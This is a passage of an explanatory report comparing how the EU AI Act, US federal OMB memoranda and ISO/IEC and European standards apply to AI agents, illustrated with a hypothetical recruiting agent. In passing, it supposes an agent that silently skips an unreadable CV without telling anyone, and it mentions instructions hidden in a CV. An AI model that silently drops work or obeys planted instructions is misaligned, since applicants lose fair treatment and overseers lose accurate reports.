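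The Act therefore does not require the agent's provider to set up a risk management system under Article 9, prepare Annex IV technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, or complete a conformity assessment. The deployer does not have to assign someone to oversee the agent or keep its logs for six months. The Act's bans still apply, as do its transparency rules if the agent deals directly with people or generates certain content. Data protection law covers the personal details on the invoices, and accounting law and the company's auditors will require records of payments.

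If this agent misreads a bank account number and sends €400,000 to a stranger, the AI Act does not require anyone to have recorded the steps that led to the transfer. The recruiting agent's provider, by contrast, must build in logging even if every applicant gets a fair score. The Act classifies systems by the rights and safety at stake in their intended use, so the number of actions an agent takes without approval and the amount of money it can move do not affect whether Annex III covers it.

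## US executive policy from 2023 to 2025: duties for federal agencies

The recruiting vendor's American customer is a federal agency, and most of its AI duties are in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, calls these memoranda "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn general principles into structures and procedures.

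### The Biden order and its memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" (general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a serious risk to security) to report to the government, including on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave). The order's interim threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order relied on the Defense Production Act for this duty, which might not affect most AI systems. The recruiting vendor would not have had to report, though the developer of its model might have.

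The order also covered agencies' own use of AI. On 28 March 2024 OMB set out the agencies' duties in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The memorandum also set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply them or stop using any system that did not comply. OMB could extend that deadline by up to a year for a particular use.

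### What the revocation left standing

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The revocation ended the developers' reporting duty but not M-24-10. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. On 23 January, Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). M-24-10 remained in force until 3 April, about ten weeks after the revocation, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

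Congress had also limited how much a new president could remove. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and a later statute requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. A president can rewrite the minimum practices but cannot end the inventory requirement by executive order.

### When an agency's AI is high-impact

M-25-21 merges the two Biden categories into one. AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or acting, and the result affects any of the following in a legal, binding, material or significant way:

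- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information.

The memorandum has no separate rules for agents, but it covers them. It takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence statute, and that definition includes "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by planning and acting. The memorandum's description of risk covers an application that silently declines to take an action. A recruiting agent that skips a CV it can't open, without telling anyone, would be an example.

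OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, and one is deciding the terms of federal employment, including pre-employment screening and hiring. The presumption is narrower than it was in 2024, when M-24-10 applied it to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome. M-25-21 applies it to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. An agent that influences a recruiter by ranking applicants fits the 2024 wording more easily than the 2025 wording.

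### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, an agency must carry out seven practices. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | For the recruiting agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan to reduce risks | Run 400 past applications and compare the scores with those of experienced staff |
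| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, benefits, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and dates for reassessment | Explain why ranking by agent beats the current process, and for whom it might be worse |
| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible, to detect harm and unforeseen changes | Compare scores before and after a model update |
| Operator training | Periodic training and assessment specific to the system | Teach recruiters what a score of 59 means |
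| Human oversight and accountability | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Hold every rejection until a recruiter confirms it |
| Remedies or appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let applicant 212 ask a person to reread the application |
| Public feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Put a comment form on the vacancy page |

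For the impact assessment, a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. Anyone investigating a bad rejection would therefore know which official to ask first. Under the AI Act, the provider signs a declaration about its product, whereas in the US the organisation that decided to use the system signs.

Testing is harder for an agency that has bought a finished product. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it must query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Both methods can show that the agent scores two similar applicants differently, but they may not show that it searched the database for only one of them.

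M-25-21 contains no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to build in event logs. It calls for agencies to develop, where possible, processes that make their monitoring traceable, but it doesn't specify what an agent must record. Federal records law can't be relied on to require such logs either. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* that, under new National Archives guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record. An agency that wants all 4,800 actions on file should require that in the contract.

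### What OMB kept and what it dropped

Most of the structure survived the change of administration.

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment with independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of harmful decisions | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Notice to a person after an adverse AI-assisted decision | Yes | No |
| Option to choose a human instead of the AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
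| Separate check for differences in performance between demographic groups | Yes | No, though assessments and monitoring still cover unlawful discrimination |
| Consultation of affected communities | Yes | Replaced by a general feedback option |
| Who can decide that a listed use is outside the category | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |

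For a rejected applicant, the loss of notice matters most, because Applicant 212 can hardly ask for a human to review the agent's work without knowing that an agent did it.

M-25-21 also dropped a requirement that matters specifically for agents. M-24-10 had required agencies to identify any decisions or actions that the AI could not take without additional human oversight. For the recruiting agent, this would have meant a short list of actions, such as "send a rejection" and "withdraw an interview", that an engineer could block in the software until a person approved them. M-25-21 requires only oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", though an agency can still write the list voluntarily.

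### Officers, inventories and ways out

M-25-21 gave each agency 60 days to retain or designate a chief AI officer. The officer promotes the use of AI, tracks high-impact uses centrally, oversees compliance and sets up the independent reviews. The largest agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board, chaired by an official at deputy-secretary level.

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The recruiting agent would appear as one entry. The public can learn from the list that the system exists, but not what it did on a particular day.

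A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary with the justification.

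Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. The agency should still let people opt in or out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. Agencies could use this exemption in hiring. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes a pilot in which AI agents interview applicants to the Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists for two-year posts. The agents ask standard questions and summarise the recordings for hiring managers.

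For each high-impact use that was not a pilot or covered by a waiver, an agency had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices, and it must safely discontinue any such use that does not comply.

### How far agencies had complied by April 2026

Compliance was uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Of the agencies the article describes, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most convincing record. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

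Other agencies' published inventories had gaps. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring protocols as still in development. The State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered the reporters.

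Some agencies reclassified systems. The Energy Department, for example, relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products as not high-impact, which removed the duty to apply the practices. This may have been justified, since a general office assistant is often not a principal basis for a decision. But because agencies can reclassify systems, a falling count of high-impact systems is poor evidence of falling risk. Agencies rarely used waivers, the alternative that requires public justification. FedScoop described one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a system that the Energy Department did not classify as high-impact.

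The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. Both agencies fell short at the first step, which is to classify each system so that the agency knows whether it must test it.

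### The recruiting agent inside a federal agency

The recruiting agent falls within OMB's presumption because it screens applicants for federal jobs. Whether the presumption continues to apply depends mostly on what the recruiter does. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (27 August 2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took the view that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM consulted OMB, but each agency remains responsible for its own determination.

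OPM applies this even to systems that score and rank candidates, on several conditions. An official must certify the crediting plan, which sets out how the agency awards points for experience and skills. Each score must trace to that plan and to the applicant's own responses. The official must also review the whole application, and would have to reach the same result from the source documents.

OPM tells agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials merely sign off on the agent's output. The recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in ten minutes spends two seconds on each, so the agency would have to follow all seven practices. Reviewing 400 applications at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, much of the time the agency bought the agent to save.

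The agent's freedom to choose its steps causes a further problem. For applicant 212, it searched for an earlier application. If that search lowered the score and the crediting plan doesn't mention earlier applications, even a diligent official cannot derive the score from the plan. Under OPM's reasoning, the use would then be high-impact.

The European Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final decision. OPM's approach gives agencies a reason to review applications properly, because doing so spares them the other duties. But it also lifts testing and monitoring requirements from tools that may still influence the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), objects that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically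 have a large bearing on the decision. This objection is persuasive for rankings, because an official who has already seen how applicants rank may find it hard to read their files afresh.

Staff cuts make the condition harder to meet. An Agriculture Department IT official said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

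If the agency concludes that the agent is not high-impact, an official must document why. OPM adds that the agency must still verify that the agent applies veterans' preference correctly, that disabled applicants can use the process, and that each hiring action is documented and auditable. The last requirement may help an investigator more than anything in M-25-21, although OPM doesn't specify what the record must contain.

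### What the vendor must disclose

These policies affect vendors through their contracts with agencies. M-25-21 recommends terms that bar a vendor from using an agency's data to train commercial AI unless the agency expressly agrees. M-25-22, the companion memorandum on procurement, was issued the same day. The National Law Review notes that the two memoranda strongly favor American-made AI, which would put European vendors at a disadvantage.

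On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers that keep them free of top-down ideological bias. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the same day, setting two principles for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that models are factually accurate and open about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

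The Action Plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation. Its four functions are govern (assign roles and set policy), map (identify the context and the risks), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). M-24-10 encouraged agencies to draw on the framework for practices beyond the minimum, while M-25-21 does not mention it. The recruiting vendor could use the four functions to organise its risk work, but following them would not by itself meet OMB's requirements or those of the AI Act.

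OMB turned the July order into contract terms on 11 December 2025 with M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It applies to language models inside other software, and so to the recruiting agent. An agency must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, usually written by the model's developer;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
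- resources that help users operate the product properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

If its planned use calls for more information, the agency can request the system prompts (the model's standing instructions), which Annex IV of the AI Act does not expressly list, and any filters or fine-tuning the vendor added. The agency may also ask about changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulation, so the vendor might have to disclose changes it made for a customer in Spain.

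These documents mostly concern what a model writes. M-26-04 does not call for information about which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has or whether software can block its actions. An agency could learn that the model gives balanced answers about politics and still not know that the agent can delete applications.

Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. They are to make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

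### The same agent at a private company

If a logistics company in Ohio buys the same agent to recruit warehouse managers, the memoranda impose no duties on the company. M-25-21 states that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. OMB therefore does not require the company to conduct an impact assessment, appoint a chief AI officer, keep an inventory or have anyone confirm the agent's decisions before it rejects all 400 applicants. Federal discrimination law still applies to the company's hiring, and state AI laws may too, though President Trump's December 2025 order seeks to limit them.

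A company does not come under these duties merely by selling to the government. M-25-21 covers AI that an agency, or someone acting on its behalf, develops, uses or acquires. A federal contractor that uses the agent to hire its office staff would ordinarily be outside it, and M-26-04 expressly excludes AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. The vendor could give the Ohio company the same model card and test results it prepared for the agency, but it would be obliged to do so only if the company negotiated for them.

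## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards drafted beside it

The federal memoranda don't help the Ohio logistics company, but it can decide to buy only from vendors with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Spanish employer can set the same condition, which is much of the appeal of an international standard. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, approved the project in October 2020, according to a history by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard appeared in December 2023, so much of the drafting came before ChatGPT. None of the requirements is specific to agents.

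### How the management system works

An organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. For the recruiting vendor, this involves roughly the following:

- **Clause 4, context:** The vendor decides which AI systems the management system covers, and identifies who has a stake in them, such as applicants, employers and regulators.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
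- **Clause 6, planning:** The vendor sets objectives, assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls and plans changes.
- **Clause 7, support:** It provides competent staff, other resources and controlled documents.
- **Clause 8, operation:** It puts the plans into practice, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** It measures results, audits itself and reports to management.
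- **Clause 10, improvement:** It corrects failures and removes their causes.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same sequence of clauses as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a firm that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse its internal audits and document control.

Under clause 4, the vendor chooses the scope of its certification. It could certify the team behind a CV-formatting tool, leave out the recruiting agent, and still advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The scope is written on the certificate, and a buyer should read it first.

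#### From a risk to a control

Under clause 6, the vendor first sets criteria for the risks it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and compares the results with those criteria.

Suppose the vendor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and acts on anything above 9. One risk is that the agent copies a line from an applicant's medical certificate into an email to the hiring manager. With a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, the score is 12, so the vendor must act. If the vendor had put the likelihood at 2, the score would be 8 and it would not have to act. These numbers are invented, and the standard prescribes no scale. An auditor can challenge a careless estimate but has no official figure to compare it with.

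Next, the vendor chooses controls and compares them with the list in Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. It writes a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. A separate impact assessment covers what the agent's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society. The vendor must consider the results in its risk assessment.

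#### The Annex A controls that matter for agents

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on each. These are the most relevant to the recruiting agent:

- **Roles (A.3.2):** The vendor defines and assigns responsibilities, including, for example, who may change the agent's standing instructions.
- **Reporting of concerns (A.3.3):** Staff need a way to report concerns. An engineer who notices that the agent looks up some applicants' earlier applications and not others' should know whom to tell.
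- **Impact assessment (A.5.2 to A.5.5):** The vendor sets up an assessment process, documents the results, and covers effects on individuals, groups and society.
- **Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6):** It defines what the agent needs once it is running, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- **Technical documentation (A.6.2.7):** It works out what users, partners and authorities each need to know, and supplies it.
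- **Event logs (A.6.2.8):** It decides when to keep logs, and at a minimum keeps them while the system is in use.
- **Intended use (A.9.4):** An organisation that uses an AI system makes sure that staff follow its intended use and documentation. This matters more to the Spanish employer, if it seeks its own certificate.
- **Suppliers and customers (A.10.2 to A.10.4):** The vendor divides responsibilities among the parties, checks that suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI, and considers what customers need.

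None of the 38 controls specifically limits what an agent may do with each of its tools. Control A.4.4, titled "tooling resources", mainly covers what developers use to build a system, such as algorithms and evaluation methods.

However, an organisation must add its own controls to the list if its risks call for them. The vendor could add a control requiring software outside the model to block any rejection that a recruiter has not confirmed. Once that control is in the management system, auditors can check that it works. This is probably the best way to adapt ISO/IEC 42001 to agents, but it depends on the vendor recognising the risk.

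#### Five lines of a statement of applicability

The vendor records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. Five lines of an invented statement might look like this:

| Control | Vendor's entry | Evidence an auditor would ask for | What the auditor would not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.3.2 Roles | Included: the head of product approves every change to the agent's instructions | Job description, approvals for recent changes, an interview | Whether the head of product read each change before approving it |
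| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Included: scores affect people's livelihoods | The assessment, its date, and proof that staff acted on it | Whether the agent treated applicant 212 fairly |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Included: logging is on whenever a customer uses the agent | Logging procedure, retention settings, a sample of entries | Most of the 4,800 actions, and the reasons for them |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded: the vendor trains no model | Design documents and contracts confirming this | How the model's developer prepared its training data |
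| A.10.3 Suppliers | Included: the agent relies on another firm's model | Supplier reviews, and contract terms on notice of model updates | The developer's internal tests, unless it shares them |

An auditor might well dispute the exclusion, because the vendor still prepares CVs for its own tests.

Sampling limits what an auditor can learn from the logs. If one action in every 1,000 goes wrong, there are about five errors per vacancy, and an auditor who checks 25 entries at random has a 97.5% chance of seeing none of them. The sample would still show that logging is switched on, which is what the control requires.

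### How certification works

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If the vendor wants one, the process goes like this:

1. The vendor runs its management system long enough to produce records, including an internal audit and a management review.
2. It hires a certification body and agrees the scope. Accredited certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI, such as the expertise that auditors need.
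3. In stage 1, auditors review the main documents and judge whether the vendor is ready.
4. In stage 2, they interview staff, sample records and check whether the controls work in practice.
5. The vendor corrects any failures. A major one, such as having no impact assessment for the agent, holds up the certificate until the auditors have verified the correction.
6. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before it expires.

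ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Before then, certifiers issued certificates under the general rules, without final AI-specific ones.

A certificate is evidence that, within the stated scope and at the time of the audit, the vendor had a working management system that met the standard. It is not evidence of how any particular agent behaves. If the model's developer releases an update a month after the audit, the agent may start ranking people differently while the certificate remains valid. The vendor should treat the update as a significant change and reassess the risks, but the auditors may not check for another 11 months whether it did.

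### The supporting documents

SC 42 has also produced or started more detailed documents on parts of this work. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, gives the status of the unfinished ones as of July 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published July 2022; two amendments begun |
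| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Published February 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | Published May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 explains when and how to do an impact assessment and what to document. Both are guidance, so the vendor can use them to prepare for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit but can't get a certificate for following them.

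ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how to observe a system's state, how to transfer control from the system to a person or another system, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. These issues arise whenever a recruiter stops the agent halfway through processing an applicant. SC 42 proposed the work in April 2021 for automated systems of all kinds. ISO/IEC 42105 will extend it with guidance on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, according to Genorma's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. A ballot on the committee draft of ISO/IEC 42105 began in December 2024.

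The logging standard could matter most for investigations, because under Article 12 of the AI Act two compliant vendors can keep logs that nobody can compare. In October 2024, SC 42 agreed that ISO/IEC 24970 would provide requirements and guidance on an "information model" for logging events, which defines the kinds of entry in a log and how they relate to one another (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). If vendors adopted the same model, an investigator could follow the foreign diploma from the recruiting agent to the agent that checks qualifications, but only if the model has a field for handovers, which the agreed scope does not mention.

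#### What the vocabulary and the new projects say about agents

ISO/IEC 22989 already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. This reflects an older and broader use of the word in AI research, and a robot vacuum cleaner could qualify. The definition does not mention software tools or human approval, the two features that cause most of the regulatory problems with the recruiting agent.

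SC 42 may revise it. Genorma reports that a first amendment to the vocabulary went to a committee ballot in October 2024, and the German standards body DIN reports that work on a second began a year later. SC 42 also planned an expert review before the standard's regular review in 2027. None of these public entries mentions agents.

The lists of new work for summer 2026 contain little on the subject either. ISO (2026) listed one SC 42 proposal for July, a framework for describing AI systems "as object of conformity assessment". It goes with another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Together they could support product certificates, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't offer, for systems like the recruiting agent.

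ISO's August list of proposals includes a governance framework for "managing agent trustworthiness", but it comes from the committee on blockchain and distributed ledgers, and its title does not say that the agents are AI. An agent project could still have begun outside the two months of proposals checked here. In the US, NIST has begun standards work specifically on agents.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for Article 17

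ISO/IEC 42001 at first seems to offer a ready-made way to meet Article 17's requirement for a quality management system. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the standard with Article 17 item by item. All three writers work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification.

They find no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 for three of Article 17's requirements: a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents to authorities, and procedures for communicating with authorities. The standard's control on communicating incidents covers only a system's users. A certified vendor would therefore have a plan for telling the Spanish employer that the agent had marked down disabled applicants, but might have none for reporting this to the Spanish authority within 15 days.

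Other requirements overlap only in part. ISO/IEC 42001 covers testing as an organisational process, while Article 17 requires procedures to design, test and verify the high-risk system itself. The vendor could also use its statement of applicability to justify excluding an ISO data control, but not to opt out of a legal duty.

The two texts also define risk differently. ISO management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which includes the possibility that a competitor releases a better agent. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A vendor could therefore run an excellent ISO risk process while focusing much of it on lost sales.

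#### What EN 18286 adds

The separate standard the Commission requested became EN 18286. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC developed it in their joint AI committee, JTC 21. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the ISO 9000 definition refers to requirements in general, such as a customer's.

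According to Naderi and colleagues, most of the clauses resemble those of ISO/IEC 42001, with high overlap on leadership, planning, staff and documents. Clauses 8 and 9 cover the product's life cycle: requirements for each AI system, checks between development stages, data management, technical documentation, monitoring after the sale and incident reports. The vendor can keep one set of common procedures but needs separate evidence for each system. If it sold both a recruiting agent and an interview-scoring agent, it would need test results for each.

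Although the provider of the invoice agent is not subject to Article 17, it could also adopt EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses for a provider with no high-risk systems, and another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% depends on legal duties that such a provider doesn't have. They conclude that the provider would find the standard useful as a management tool but could not use it to show regulatory conformity.

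### How a European standard gains legal effect

The process begins when the Commission requests standards. It requested them for AI in May 2023, well before the Act was adopted, according to its Joint Research Centre. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. A draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, even if they don't belong to it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

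A published standard has no special legal status until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission cites a standard only after reviewing the text and finding that it accurately reflects the Act.

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to get through the whole process:

- **30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026:** Public enquiry, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Smith is also the project editor of the ISO/IEC logging standard.
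- **11 June 2026:** The formal vote closes, according to iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
- **July 2026:** Publication, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July.
- **14 October 2026:** The standard takes legal effect after the Commission cites it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses. If the recruiting vendor follows EN 18286, a Spanish authority that doubts its quality management system has to show what is wrong with it. The vendor gets no such presumption for the agent's logs, scores or cybersecurity. The vendor does not need a certificate, because the presumption comes from following the standard.

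In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. But Smith describes EN 18286 as intended to give a presumption for Article 17, and the Commission's decision to cite the standard suggests the same. A vendor that plans to rely on the presumption should still have a lawyer read the decision.

#### The other drafts

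The rest of the set deals with the product requirements. The statuses below are those that Portail Qualité gave in July 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development |
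| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The "pr" marks a draft. Sources disagree about how JTC 21 has divided prEN 18229. Portail Qualité lists a third part on human oversight, while Naderi and colleagues say part 1 covers logging, transparency and oversight, and part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. Both sources date from July 2026, so a vendor should check a draft's title before buying it.

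The European standards are late. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the original deadline was April 2025, and a new request moved it to August 2026. The projected delivery date in those slides was already the second half of 2026. The EU cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in October 2025. ETUC reported that their technical board allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, and asked it to form small drafting groups from experts who were already active. When JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A gap that a trade union spotted in the logging draft could therefore remain in the published version.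 EN 18286 did go to a formal vote.

Several members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office had earlier asked how the Commission reviews standards, how transparent the process is and whom it includes.

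#### What is known about their treatment of agents

Very little about the European standards is public, and none of their titles mentions agents. The official scope of EN 18286, reproduced by StandICT.eu, covers organisations that provide AI systems, primarily high-risk ones, in any sector. That includes the recruiting vendor, but the scope does not address anything specific to its product.

The draft standards on logging and cybersecurity matter most here, and both are unfinished. The logging standard could require a record each time one agent passes a task to another, and the cybersecurity standard could address instructions hidden in a CV. If neither does, a vendor could gain the presumption of conformity on logging while leaving the diploma handover out of its records, unless the Commission limited its citation of the standard.

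In September 2025, the technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, so a separate European standard for agents would have had to wait. According to ETUC, JTC 21's working groups have to finish dealing with the enquiry comments on the requested standards before they can start anything else. The pause makes sense for a committee that has missed its deadlines, but it came while agents were spreading quickly.

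### Whether a certificate is worth having

ISO/IEC 42001 is useful in practice because it gives buyers and suppliers common terms. A vendor with 60 customers might otherwise have to answer 60 different questionnaires about who approves changes and how it handles complaints. With a certificate, it can show that an outsider has checked these arrangements, and it can ask its own suppliers for the same proof. Preparing for certification also helps, because someone has to decide who is responsible for the agent's instructions before an applicant complains about them.

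CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* makes a similar case for EN 18286, saying that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard and pressed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability.

Critics object that certification rewards paperwork. The vendor chooses the scope, sets the risk criteria, selects the controls and pays the certifier. Auditors check the vendor's practice largely against its own procedures, so a vendor that misses two of its promised monthly bias checks may receive a finding, while one that promised only an annual check passes. Certifiers also benefit from demand for audits. The BSI slides state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. This is wrong for recruitment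 systems, whose vendors assess their own products.

The criticism is stronger for agents than for most software. A calculator does the same thing every time, so a good procedure for building one makes correct answers very likely. The recruiting agent chooses its steps again for each applicant, so a good procedure for building it gives less assurance that the next result will be correct.

A buyer who wants to know how fairly the agent ranks people needs more than a certificate. The Ohio company could request the statement of applicability, the full log of one test vacancy, and a trial on 50 of its own past applications with the names removed. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the vendor to agree to any of these, so the company should ask before it signs the contract.

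## Whether rules written for single systems fit agents

In 2025 companies began selling agents as ordinary business products, and lawyers began to ask whether the AI Act suits software that chooses its own steps. Most participants accept that the Act applies to the recruiting agent. They disagree about whether the vendor and the Spanish employer can comply, and whether compliance would make applicant 212 any safer.

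### Coverage and fit

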